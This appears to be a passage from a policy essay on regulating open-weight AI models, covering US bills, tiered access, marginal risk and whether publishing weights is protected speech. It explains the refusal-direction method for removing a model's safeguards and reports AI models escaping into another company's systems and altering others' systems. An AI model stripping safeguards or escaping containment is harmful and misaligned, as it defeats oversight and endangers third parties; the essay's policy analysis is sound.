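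The heavier duties, however, depend on the size of the company. A "large" developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Only large developers have to write a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The independent organisations' fuller assessments are for "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion. A startup that spent $800 million, trained a model above the threshold and posted the weights would have to publish information about the model, but it would not need a framework or an audit. A much richer company hosting a similar model would face all of these duties, even though it could still withdraw the model.

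Another provision limits how developers may argue about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. The July text excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could cite a textbook to use this exclusion, but not a rival's open-weight model. The limit is sensible, because otherwise each company could use the last dangerous release to justify the next. It is incomplete, however, because the separate definition of weapons risk counts only help that is "not publicly available".

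The July text also lets officials raise the computing threshold but never lower it. Yet it directs them to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take account of more efficient training, which would require a lower threshold if efficiency keeps improving. Policy Gradients reports that the July bill also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. That power works equally well for open and hosted models before release. After an open model is released, the government could make the company take down its download page but could not remove copies already downloaded.

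The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers of advanced models to get a licence before releasing them. This makes it the clearest example of release control. Prior approval suits open weights better than an emergency power does, because it comes while the developer still holds the only copy. It also raises the most serious constitutional question, which is whether the government may license publication at all. Hashim and colleagues mention no separate rule for open weights in MONITOR or the SAFE AI Act, so how either would apply to them depends largely on whether "release" and "deployment" include posting a file.

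The SAFE AI Act would apply earliest, because government evaluators would test models before companies used them even internally. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also limit how quickly a developer's models became more capable, or the resources used to build them. These powers would apply equally whether the developer planned to host the model or release its weights.

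The draft's liability rule would be harder to apply to open weights. It makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a stranger downloads a model, trains away its refusals and runs it as an agent that damages a hospital's network, a court would have to decide whether the model that acted was still the developer's. A developer who expects a court to decide that it was may choose not to release the weights, even though the rule doesn't forbid releasing them.

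Any of these schemes would need enough skilled evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about an earlier proposal for compulsory testing, whose effectiveness would have depended on CAISI's capacity. It suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. The SAFE AI Act is closest to that advice. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and any open model released before then would stay public. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost at once.

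Lawmakers can easily write rules with only hosted models in mind, as a narrower bill shows. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. No developer can do that to a copy on someone else's computer. Read strictly, the requirement would therefore prevent those developers from posting weights. If it covers only the copies they control, as SB 1047's shutdown rule did, it would leave open-weight models largely unaffected.

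### A federal review that reportedly leaves out open weights

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models without waiting for Congress. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported on 5 August that open-weight models from American companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy thinks the exemption seems to extend to Chinese open models too, and attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on open models.

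MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may face export controls or another intervention. Pressure on developers has since grown. In December, Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

If the reports are right, the exemption gets the risk backwards in one important respect, because the government checks models that a provider could still correct or withdraw and skips models that nobody can correct or withdraw once their weights are public. MacCarthy gives the example of Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta planned to post. Its predecessor had altered another company's systems, and MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to spare the newer model the same testing because Meta intends to publish it. The exemption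 could also give a company that expects a difficult review a reason to post its model's weights.

There is some reason to review closed models first, since they are usually more advanced and reviewers will learn about a new danger before open models catch up. Reviewers will then know what kind of ability to look for, but not whether a particular open model has it. A closed model may also pass review because of filters and monitoring that its open equivalent will not have.

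MacCarthy would ban models that fail a compulsory safety review and enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud computing companies. Determined attackers might still find copies, but most businesses would not use a model they could get only from criminals. MacCarthy would also require developers outside American jurisdiction to pass the review before selling in the United States, and would use that requirement to seek an agreement with China. Exempting open models would give up this leverage over the Chinese companies that release them.

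## The view that law should govern developers and degrees of access

Rules on use and rules on release don't easily cover a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself, and both tend to treat publication as all or nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead place duties on the few large companies at the frontier, whatever they build and whether or not they publish it. Özcan and colleagues would still regulate models but replace the choice between open and closed with several degrees of access.

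### Duties that follow the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute on research into models that could "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks" at roughly human level or above. A "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another sum or count only spending on computing power. The definition does not depend on how a company trains its models or who can use them.

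They chose spending because they expect it to change more slowly than training methods. When lawmakers first proposed thresholds based on training computation, the standard view was that about 99 percent of it would go into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which had learned through trial and error to work through a question before answering. It performs better when it gets more computing time for each answer, and a threshold on training computation does not count that time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. A test based on the developer's spending does not require guessing which of its models will be dangerous.

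Training computation is also getting harder to count. Regulators have to decide whether to count work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to count computation used to produce artificial training data. Spending is hard to define too, because a company would have to separate research on general models from research on, say, recommending videos. But accountants and tax officials already have practice with such disputes.

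Lawmakers could instead base the duties on dangerous abilities. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities and keep it current. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new duties. CAISI's own tests could reduce that problem, but only if they included models whose developers had reported nothing.

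A spending test still depends on advanced AI remaining expensive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the race to scale up pretraining helped regulators because it required scarce computing power and energy, which they could trace to a few large companies. The test would still work if those companies changed how they train their models, but it would work much less well if small companies learned to build equally capable ones.

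### What the companies would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without choosing among them. At a minimum, companies would disclose how they test for safety and whether they have found dangerous abilities. Stronger rules could require a written plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble the regulation of nuclear power plants, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

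Rules of this kind can avoid the question of when an updated model counts as new, which the FRONTIER Act tries to settle by defining a substantial modification. A company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running, and report separately before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. The rules can also cover dangers that do not come from any single model. For example, a company might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but knows little about pathogens, and a weaker model that knows a great deal about them. Each might pass a test on its own, but the two could be dangerous together.

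By June 2026 Ball had a more specific plan, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. The government would certify private auditors to check each laboratory against its own published safety framework and examine how it manages the use of AI to build better AI. The government had just asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of users, and Ball thought nobody knew what a laboratory had to do to get a model approved. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, so every week of delay is expensive. An audit of the company can continue while it sells its models.

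Ball was about to join OpenAI, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reported, and so had an interest in how the government treats large developers. The essay presented the views as Ball's own, and the 2025 proposal predates the job. The plan would also impose duties on OpenAI that smaller rivals would not face.

The harder problem is whether the auditors would do the job well. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, compares similar schemes to credit ratings, where the companies being rated pay the raters. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's chief executive, doubts that people with the necessary skills would audit laboratories when they could earn far more working in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors deep access to confidential information and sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to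 withstand deception. Even a skilled auditor could do little if the law required only that a company follow its own undemanding plan.

Some supporters see audits as a complement to private law. Independent evaluation could give insurers a basis for pricing catastrophic risks, according to an essay in *Fortune* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability for harm inadequate and in some respects perverse, and wants the government or neutral experts to investigate risks in advance.

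### A small company that publishes and a large one that does not

A company that spent $300 million in a year, partly on distilling a closed model, and published weights close to the frontier would have no duties under the sample statute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. If a company that spends less can follow that closely, the public could download abilities that the largest developers had been required to report only half a year earlier. The reports would give hospitals and software companies some time to prepare, but would not give the government any power over the release.

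Congress could lower the threshold to $250 million, but that would cover more startups. An annual threshold would also miss a company that spent $900 million a year, even after it had spent $2.7 billion in three years. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by adding up three years of spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a hybrid that would cover any developer whose training run cost at least $100 million. That might catch the $300 million company, but it would bring back the problem of deciding what counts as part of a training run.

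They admit that their approach could miss dangerous models built by companies behind the frontier. If only a few companies were building such models, separate rules for those companies might work. If the dangerous abilities spread widely, governments might consider strict limits on possessing and using powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They "do not have any very good answer" to that situation, beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

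A company might spend $5 billion and publish nothing, using its best model only to trade on financial markets. A rule on releasing weights would never apply to such a company, but the sample statute would cover it while it was still training the model. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that OpenAI disclosed its models' escape into Hugging Face's systems five days after Moonshot unveiled K3. A duty to contain and report tests would have applied to OpenAI without anyone having to decide whether a test counts as a use. Stout concludes instead that laboratories should secure their own models before asking for limits on open ones.

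Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating AI developers like banks is weaker for a large company that does post its weights. They argue that a mistake inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug manufacturer usually cannot make a drug more dangerous after shipping it. Posted weights are more like the drug, because the developer no longer controls the copies. Continuously supervising the company therefore does little to make the copies safer, and the check before release matters most.

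The proposal therefore replaces the division between knowledge and use for the largest companies, whose duties begin before they publish or sell anything. The division and its difficulties remain for everyone else.

### Letting people use a model without giving them the file

Rules about companies leave open how much access to a model other people should have. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford proposed "structured access", in which a developer lets people use an AI system at arm's length while limiting what they can do with it and preventing them from altering it. Shevlane treated AI software as a tool people could use from a distance as well as information that developers might share. Structured access lets a user benefit from a model's capability without possessing it, whereas downloading the weights provides both use and possession.

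An ordinary chatbot is a simple example, but the conditions on access can be much more detailed. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes rules that would set who may run a model, who may fine-tune it and who may build it into other products. A hospital might be allowed to fine-tune a model on medical records, for instance, while an anonymous customer could only ask it questions. Stout suggests that providers of the most sensitive abilities might check customers' identities, as banks do. Clark (2025) listed compulsory structured access and limits on releasing powerful open weights among possible measures to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

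Structured access works only as well as the provider controls its accounts. Stout reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may look like ordinary use until someone notices the accounts acting together. The laboratories did not need Anthropic's weights, because they could train their own models on the answers. Stout still thinks the provider is best placed to stop this, since it can see payments, connections and patterns of questions that no regulator can.

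When structured access works, it preserves the older division between regulating knowledge and regulating use better than a ban or an open release. Researchers can publish papers about how a model works, while the provider supervises what people do with it. But outsiders learn less, because they cannot examine the weights or check the provider's account of them.

### Four degrees of access

Özcan and colleagues develop this into a scheme for deciding how far to release each model. They describe four outcomes, though they do not number the tiers.

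Most models would remain open for anyone to download. Özcan and colleagues don't ask developers to withdraw existing models, many of which may count as low-risk under a credible standard.

If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only credentialed researchers download its weights. The scheme borrows from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which vet people who request data and hold them to security standards. For example, a university group studying why models deceive people could receive the weights.

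A more restrictive option is a sandbox, an isolated environment where researchers can experiment with the model without direct access to its weights. They could measure how often it gives dangerous advice, but some studies of its inner workings would be harder. A developer would not release a model at all if no form of access was safe enough. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave most of the world without the most capable models.

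A model's place on the scale of access would depend on tests for specific threats, such as help with a cyberattack. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. A developer could present a "safety case", which sets out precise claims about the model, the evidence for them and an argument connecting the two.

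Better safeguards could let a developer release a model more widely. Suppose a model fails the tests because it contains too much knowledge about making pathogens, and the developer keeps it in a sandbox. Researchers might later find a way to erase that knowledge without harming the model's other abilities. If the model then passed the tests, and people could not restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the developer could post the weights. Özcan and colleagues consider such methods promising but unproven.

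Movement in the other direction is much harder once people have the weights. Even a restricted download can become an open one if a single recipient leaks it. If 500 researchers each had a 0.2 percent chance of leaking the file in a year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

In March 2023, a language model that Meta had offered to approved researchers leaked online. The restricted tier therefore suits a model whose release would be undesirable but tolerable. For a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, the sandbox is much safer.

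The scheme also needs developers to apply the same standard. Özcan and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic kept closed and said might help people make weapons of mass destruction, with an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. The comparison shows how little one company's caution achieves if another can publish a similar model without comparable tests. It does not prove that DeepSeek's model was as dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons.

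Tiered release keeps a line between free publication and regulated use but moves it. People can treat weights below the threshold much like a published paper, but they need permission even to study weights above it, so this knowledge is more restricted than most published science.

### Marginal risk and the NTIA's advice to wait

Any such threshold requires a way to measure how much danger a release would add. The US telecommunications agency NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report required by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people already face from closed models, other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and weights that are already public.

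Suppose 2 in 1,000 would-be attackers could succeed with search engines and books, 4 in 1,000 with existing open models, and 5 in 1,000 with the best closed model. If 9 in 1,000 could succeed with a new open model, its marginal risk would be 4 in 1,000, the increase over the most dangerous alternative. If 9 in 1,000 could already succeed with the closed model, the new model's marginal risk would be zero, even though the danger before its release would be greater than in the first case.

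That result could make a reckless release look harmless. The NTIA therefore added that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another. The agency used marginal risk to decide whether open models should face stricter rules than comparable technology, and it wanted the government to manage the risks of closed models too.

The NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict those then available, mainly because of a lack of evidence. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if people could perfectly predict how well future models would perform. The agency also expected restrictions to slow safety research and push investment and talent abroad, while other countries might keep releasing similar models.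 Monitoring would cost the government and companies money, but it would give officials time to hire experts and develop tests.

The NTIA kept open the option of restricting certain classes of weights. It wanted the government to collect evidence, by compelling audits and disclosures if appropriate, then evaluate it and act. Evidence of unacceptable risk would justify a response. Before restricting weights in particular, officials would have to consider whether the coming models posed substantially greater marginal risks than models already public, and weigh those risks against the benefits of openness.

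The NTIA acknowledged that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release, when restricting it would do the least good. Warnings from tests of closed models would help only if open models lagged far enough behind and the closed models' developers agreed, or were required, to submit them for testing.

The NTIA's approach keeps the traditional presumption in favour of publication, so those who want a restriction must prove it is needed, even though a mistaken release of weights cannot be undone.

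The monitoring plan soon lost much of its support. In January 2025, less than six months after the NTIA published its advice, President Trump rescinded Biden's order, including its reporting requirements for advanced AI developers. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that no enforceable American framework specifically governed open-weight models. The idea of preparing first and regulating later still had advocates outside government. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend avoiding overregulation now while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

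The federal government returned to testing in 2026 with different priorities. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, discussed reports in May that the White House planned to vet frontier models before release. By late June, Ball was describing the resulting voluntary programme as licensing in all but name. The NTIA had wanted officials to gather information about both open and closed models, but the review Hess described in August reportedly exempted American open-weight models.

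## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and the tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose would also require permission for some publication. In the United States, such rules may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, depending partly on whether posting weights counts as speech. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which, like weights, people could both study and run.

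The government may be able to restrict an activity even if the First Amendment covers it. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to a law aimed at what speech expresses, which means the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. If a law has another aim and burdens speech only incidentally, courts apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and a rule that burdens speech no more than that interest requires. A law on something outside the First Amendment generally needs only a reasonable basis.

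### A book and a disk

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, because foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the US State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that explains encryption methods and prints source code for several. Officials replied that anyone could export the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the printed code, and they classified it as a defence article. They reasoned that the disk stored each program as a separate file, which a user could easily turn into running software. A reader in France could therefore buy the book and type in the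 code, but Karn could not send that reader the same code on a disk.

Karn sued and lost in 1996. The trial judge, Charles Richey, assumed that the First Amendment covered source code, but found that officials were controlling the disk because of what it helped people do, not because of the ideas on it. An appeals court sent the case back the next year without deciding the constitutional question, because the rules had changed.

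In November 1996, President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved most encryption products to the Commerce Department's export rules. He justified continued control of encryption software by its "functional capacity" rather than any "informational value". The Commerce Department continued to exempt code printed in books but controlled the same code in electronic form.

In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP got around this by exporting its source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program. Still, the exemption for print let cryptographers explain their work to foreigners. A similar exemption would do little for weights, since Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page. Moonshot's technical report is closer to Schneier's book than the weights are, because it explains the model in words.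 A government could restrict the weights without restricting the report.

### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that the State Department refused to let him export the source code or even the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and the trial court held that both were speech.

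In 1999 two of the three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also sided with Bernstein. They found that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely, test them and let colleagues check them, so the code was expressive even though a computer could also run it. They struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before publishing, because officials had too much discretion and no firm deadline. The third judge considered encryption source code a tool for building something. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, the compiled form that machines run.

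That opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, which never ruled. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, while the appeals judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, describes the rehearing as moot.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs written to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for an electronic version. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. Unlike *Bernstein*, this decision still binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan,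 Kentucky and Tennessee. The judges told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, but no court ever decided whether the export rules would have passed.

A court did reach that stage in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), and the publisher lost. Eric Corley, who ran a hackers' magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment covered both the program's source code and its object code, since programmers can read and learn from either. But it upheld an order against posting the program, because the copyright law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs.

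Krause points out that the Second Circuit looked at who receives the communication. A programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, what a program conveys to an ordinary user is sometimes protected, and code that one programmer sends another to read is generally protected. Anyone who posts a file online may be communicating in all three ways at once.

The encryption dispute ended before the courts settled it. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed people to post publicly available encryption source code without a licence, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. They still could not knowingly send it to certain embargoed countries. American companies had complained for years that foreign competitors already sold strong encryption, and the *Bernstein* ruling had added legal pressure. A trial judge dismissed Bernstein's renewed challenge in 2003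 because the government was not threatening to enforce the remaining rules. The government had given up most of the controls without conceding that they were unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

### Files that print guns

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for making a single-shot plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department ordered it to take them down under the arms-export rules that had once covered encryption. The company sued in 2015, but the trial judge refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in 2016 because of the possible harm to national security, without deciding whether the files were speech. The federal government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. Several states then sued to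 block the settlement, and responsibility for such files later passed to the Commerce Department.

New Jersey acted separately. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026), the state's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, and the legislature then passed a criminal law. The law bans giving an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or certain gun parts. The sender commits the crime even if the recipient never prints anything, so the law is a form of release control.

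Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that all computer code is protected expression. The Third Circuit rejected that argument on 12 February 2026. Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code, but does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". To tell the difference, a court should consider:

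- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

The court did not decide whether the gun files met this test. It dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had listed file formats and asserted that every file had artistic, scientific or political value "in the abstract", without explaining what the files conveyed. The trial judge had invited them to add details, but they declined.

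Each side has stressed the part of the ruling that suits it. Lawyers at Everytown, a gun-control group that filed a brief in the case, wrote New York Law Journal's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). That headline overstates the ruling, since better-explained files might still qualify as speech. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the dismissal largely to technicalities, but the new test for code is more than a technicality. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, provided judges find their code expressive enough.

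In April, the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The plaintiffs then turned to the Supreme Court, arguing that the ruling conflicts with those of other appeals courts (Defense Distributed, 2026, *Application for Extension*). Their main question is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with further signs of expressiveness (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, but the docket shows no decision yet on whether the justices will hear the case (Supreme Court, 2026, *No. 26-184*). If they do, their answer will probably shape any later case about weights.

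### Whether weights express anything

None of these rulings concerns model weights. In October 2026, Vagle still considered it unclear whether weights are speech (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks publishing model weights is generally not protected speech. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow a toy model's source code, but even an expert cannot read its weights. People mostly share weights to let a computer run the model, so weights are more like object code than an equation in a paper. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct rather than speech.

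Researchers learn a great deal from weights, but Rozenshtein argues that this does not make weights speech. He uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised the *Junger* decision in 2000. Suppose you have designed a new padlock and want to show a friend how it works. You could write a description, but your friend would learn more by taking the lock apart. If that made the padlock speech, then robbing a bank would also be speech, since it can teach someone how to rob a bank. People can learn about almost anything from the thing itself, so something more must distinguish speech. Krause used the same argument against Defense Distributed.

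Kerr's padlock example shows that weights are not speech merely because people can learn from them. But weights, unlike a padlock, are files of numbers, and people who send each other such files are often communicating, as when astronomers share measurements.

In 2024, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield defended California's SB 1047 in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that weights are almost never any person's expression, because no person writes or reads them. They added that even if weights were partly expressive, SB 1047 would have restricted them because of what they do, since the bill was aimed at models that could help cause mass casualties, whatever opinions those models expressed. Similarly, a state may ban outdoor fires in a dry year even though the ban also stops protesters from burning effigies.

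This argument is stronger than the one about readability because it would still hold if someone found a good way to read weights. It is also close to the Second Circuit's decision in *Corley*. But it protects only laws that really target dangerous abilities. The three writers accept that courts would rightly strike down a law against AI systems criticising the government. They also think California might have lost if officials had rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them.

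Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues for much stronger protection. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, says that weights are data and that the instructions are in the separate software that runs the model. A language model's weights represent a large collection of human writing, which developers choose with care, much as an editor chooses the contents of an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expressive, even when a company uses algorithms to do it.

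On readability, Paradis replies that nobody can read the etchings on a CD either, but the music is still speech. The comparison is imperfect because a CD plays back what the musician recorded, while K3 can generate arguments for either side of almost any question. Paradis acknowledges that models abstract from their sources far more than a recording does, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference matter.

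The comparison with an anthology has also become less apt as training has changed. Developers now train models partly by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, so the weights reflect which attempts succeeded as well as whose writing the developers chose. In *NetChoice* itself, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the judgment to an AI system. But developers also deliberately shape a model's tone and values, which resembles editing. Paradis's argument is therefore most convincing against laws that interfere with those choices, such as China's requirement that AI systems adhere to "socialist core values", and less convincing against a test of whether a model can break into a power company's network.

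Paradis would allow some regulation of AI even under strict scrutiny. National security can justify some restrictions on speech, and lawmakers could prohibit AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs.

A related argument is that weights are like scientific data. Few people could learn anything from a seismograph's raw output, but seismologists would reasonably object if they needed a licence to share it. Paradis assumes that the weights of specialised scientific models, such as those for protein folding, deserve the same protection as other scientific data. Rozenshtein concedes that weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training data, but replies that people mainly use them to operate a model and only occasionally to describe anything.

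Krause's opinion notes that courts have treated a book about mushrooms as expression but have likened an aeronautical chart to a compass. The chart is also full of facts, but pilots rely on it as a tool. Weights seem closer to the chart, because a user generally wants K3 to do a job and has no interest in the numbers themselves. But the chart cases were about whether a publisher was liable for a defective product, so they do not establish that the government could require a licence to print charts.

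Under Krause's test, whether publishing weights is protected may depend on who sues. An American startup that posts a model for businesses to run would struggle to explain what it is communicating to them through billions of numbers. A university laboratory might post a small model so that others can check a published experiment. It could argue, as Bernstein did, that sharing the file is part of a scientific discussion. A court might uphold a licensing law as applied to the startup but find it unconstitutional as applied to the laboratory.

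| How a court might treat posting weights | What the government would have to show | Who supports this view |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct outside the First Amendment | A reasonable basis for the rule | Trevino and Nikolich; Rozenshtein, with exceptions |
| A functional act that is partly expressive | An important interest, and no more burden on speech than it requires | The Lawfare defence of SB 1047, as a fallback |
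| Pure speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule | Paradis, for language models |

### What researchers learn from weights

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote in 2024 that leading experts had needed months just to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. Researchers have since found that some behaviour is surprisingly easy to locate.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), studied how 13 open-weight chat models refuse harmful requests. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. They could remove it from any activation x by calculating

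x′ = x − (r · x) r,

where r is the direction scaled to a length of one, and r · x measures how far x points along it. In two dimensions, if x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then r · x is 3 and x′ is (0, 4). The part along r has gone and the rest is unchanged. When the researchers did this throughout a model, it largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction instead, the model refused harmless ones.

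The researchers learned how refusal works and also showed how to remove it, since anyone with the weights can permanently build the same subtraction into them. A licence to study the weights would be hard to separate from a licence to disable the safeguards.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a similar method in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied an effect that Mark and Scher also mention, in which training a model to do something narrowly bad, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. They found a direction associated with this behaviour in one altered model, and removing it from other versions trained on different data greatly reduced their misbehaviour. This suggests that quite different kinds of bad training can change a model in much the same way, and the finding might help developers detect the problem.

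Both experiments are good evidence that weights can inform people, but the researchers learned from the weights by running the models and measuring what happened inside them, not by reading the numbers. They explained the results in papers, which the First Amendment clearly covers. They used the weights themselves more as a biologist uses a specimen than as a reader uses a book. The government can restrict plutonium without violating free speech, even though physicists learn from it.

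Weights are easier to think of as speech than plutonium is, because they consist entirely of information and other researchers may need the same file to check a result. Opponents of protection would take a risk by arguing mainly that weights are hard to read. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covers object code, which programmers also find hard to read, and better tools could make weights more readable.

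A restriction on the most capable models would not have prevented either experiment. Soligo and colleagues used a model with 14 billion weights, and the largest model in the refusal study had 72 billion. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models, and outside researchers could not study it this way if those models were never available to them.

### The rights of people who use models

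A ban on posting weights might violate users' rights even if the weights are not speech. Rozenshtein compares this to banning the sale of a video game. A game's object code may not be speech, but people have a right to play the game. Rozenshtein adds that most people use AI through hosted services and do not need the weights.

Hosted models are enough for most people, but a reporter with leaked documents may be unwilling to upload them to a company's servers, and a novelist may find that every hosted model refuses to write a particular violent scene. If the government restricted only a few models with dangerous abilities, both could use another open model. A ban on all open weights would leave them with fewer alternatives and would be harder to defend in court.

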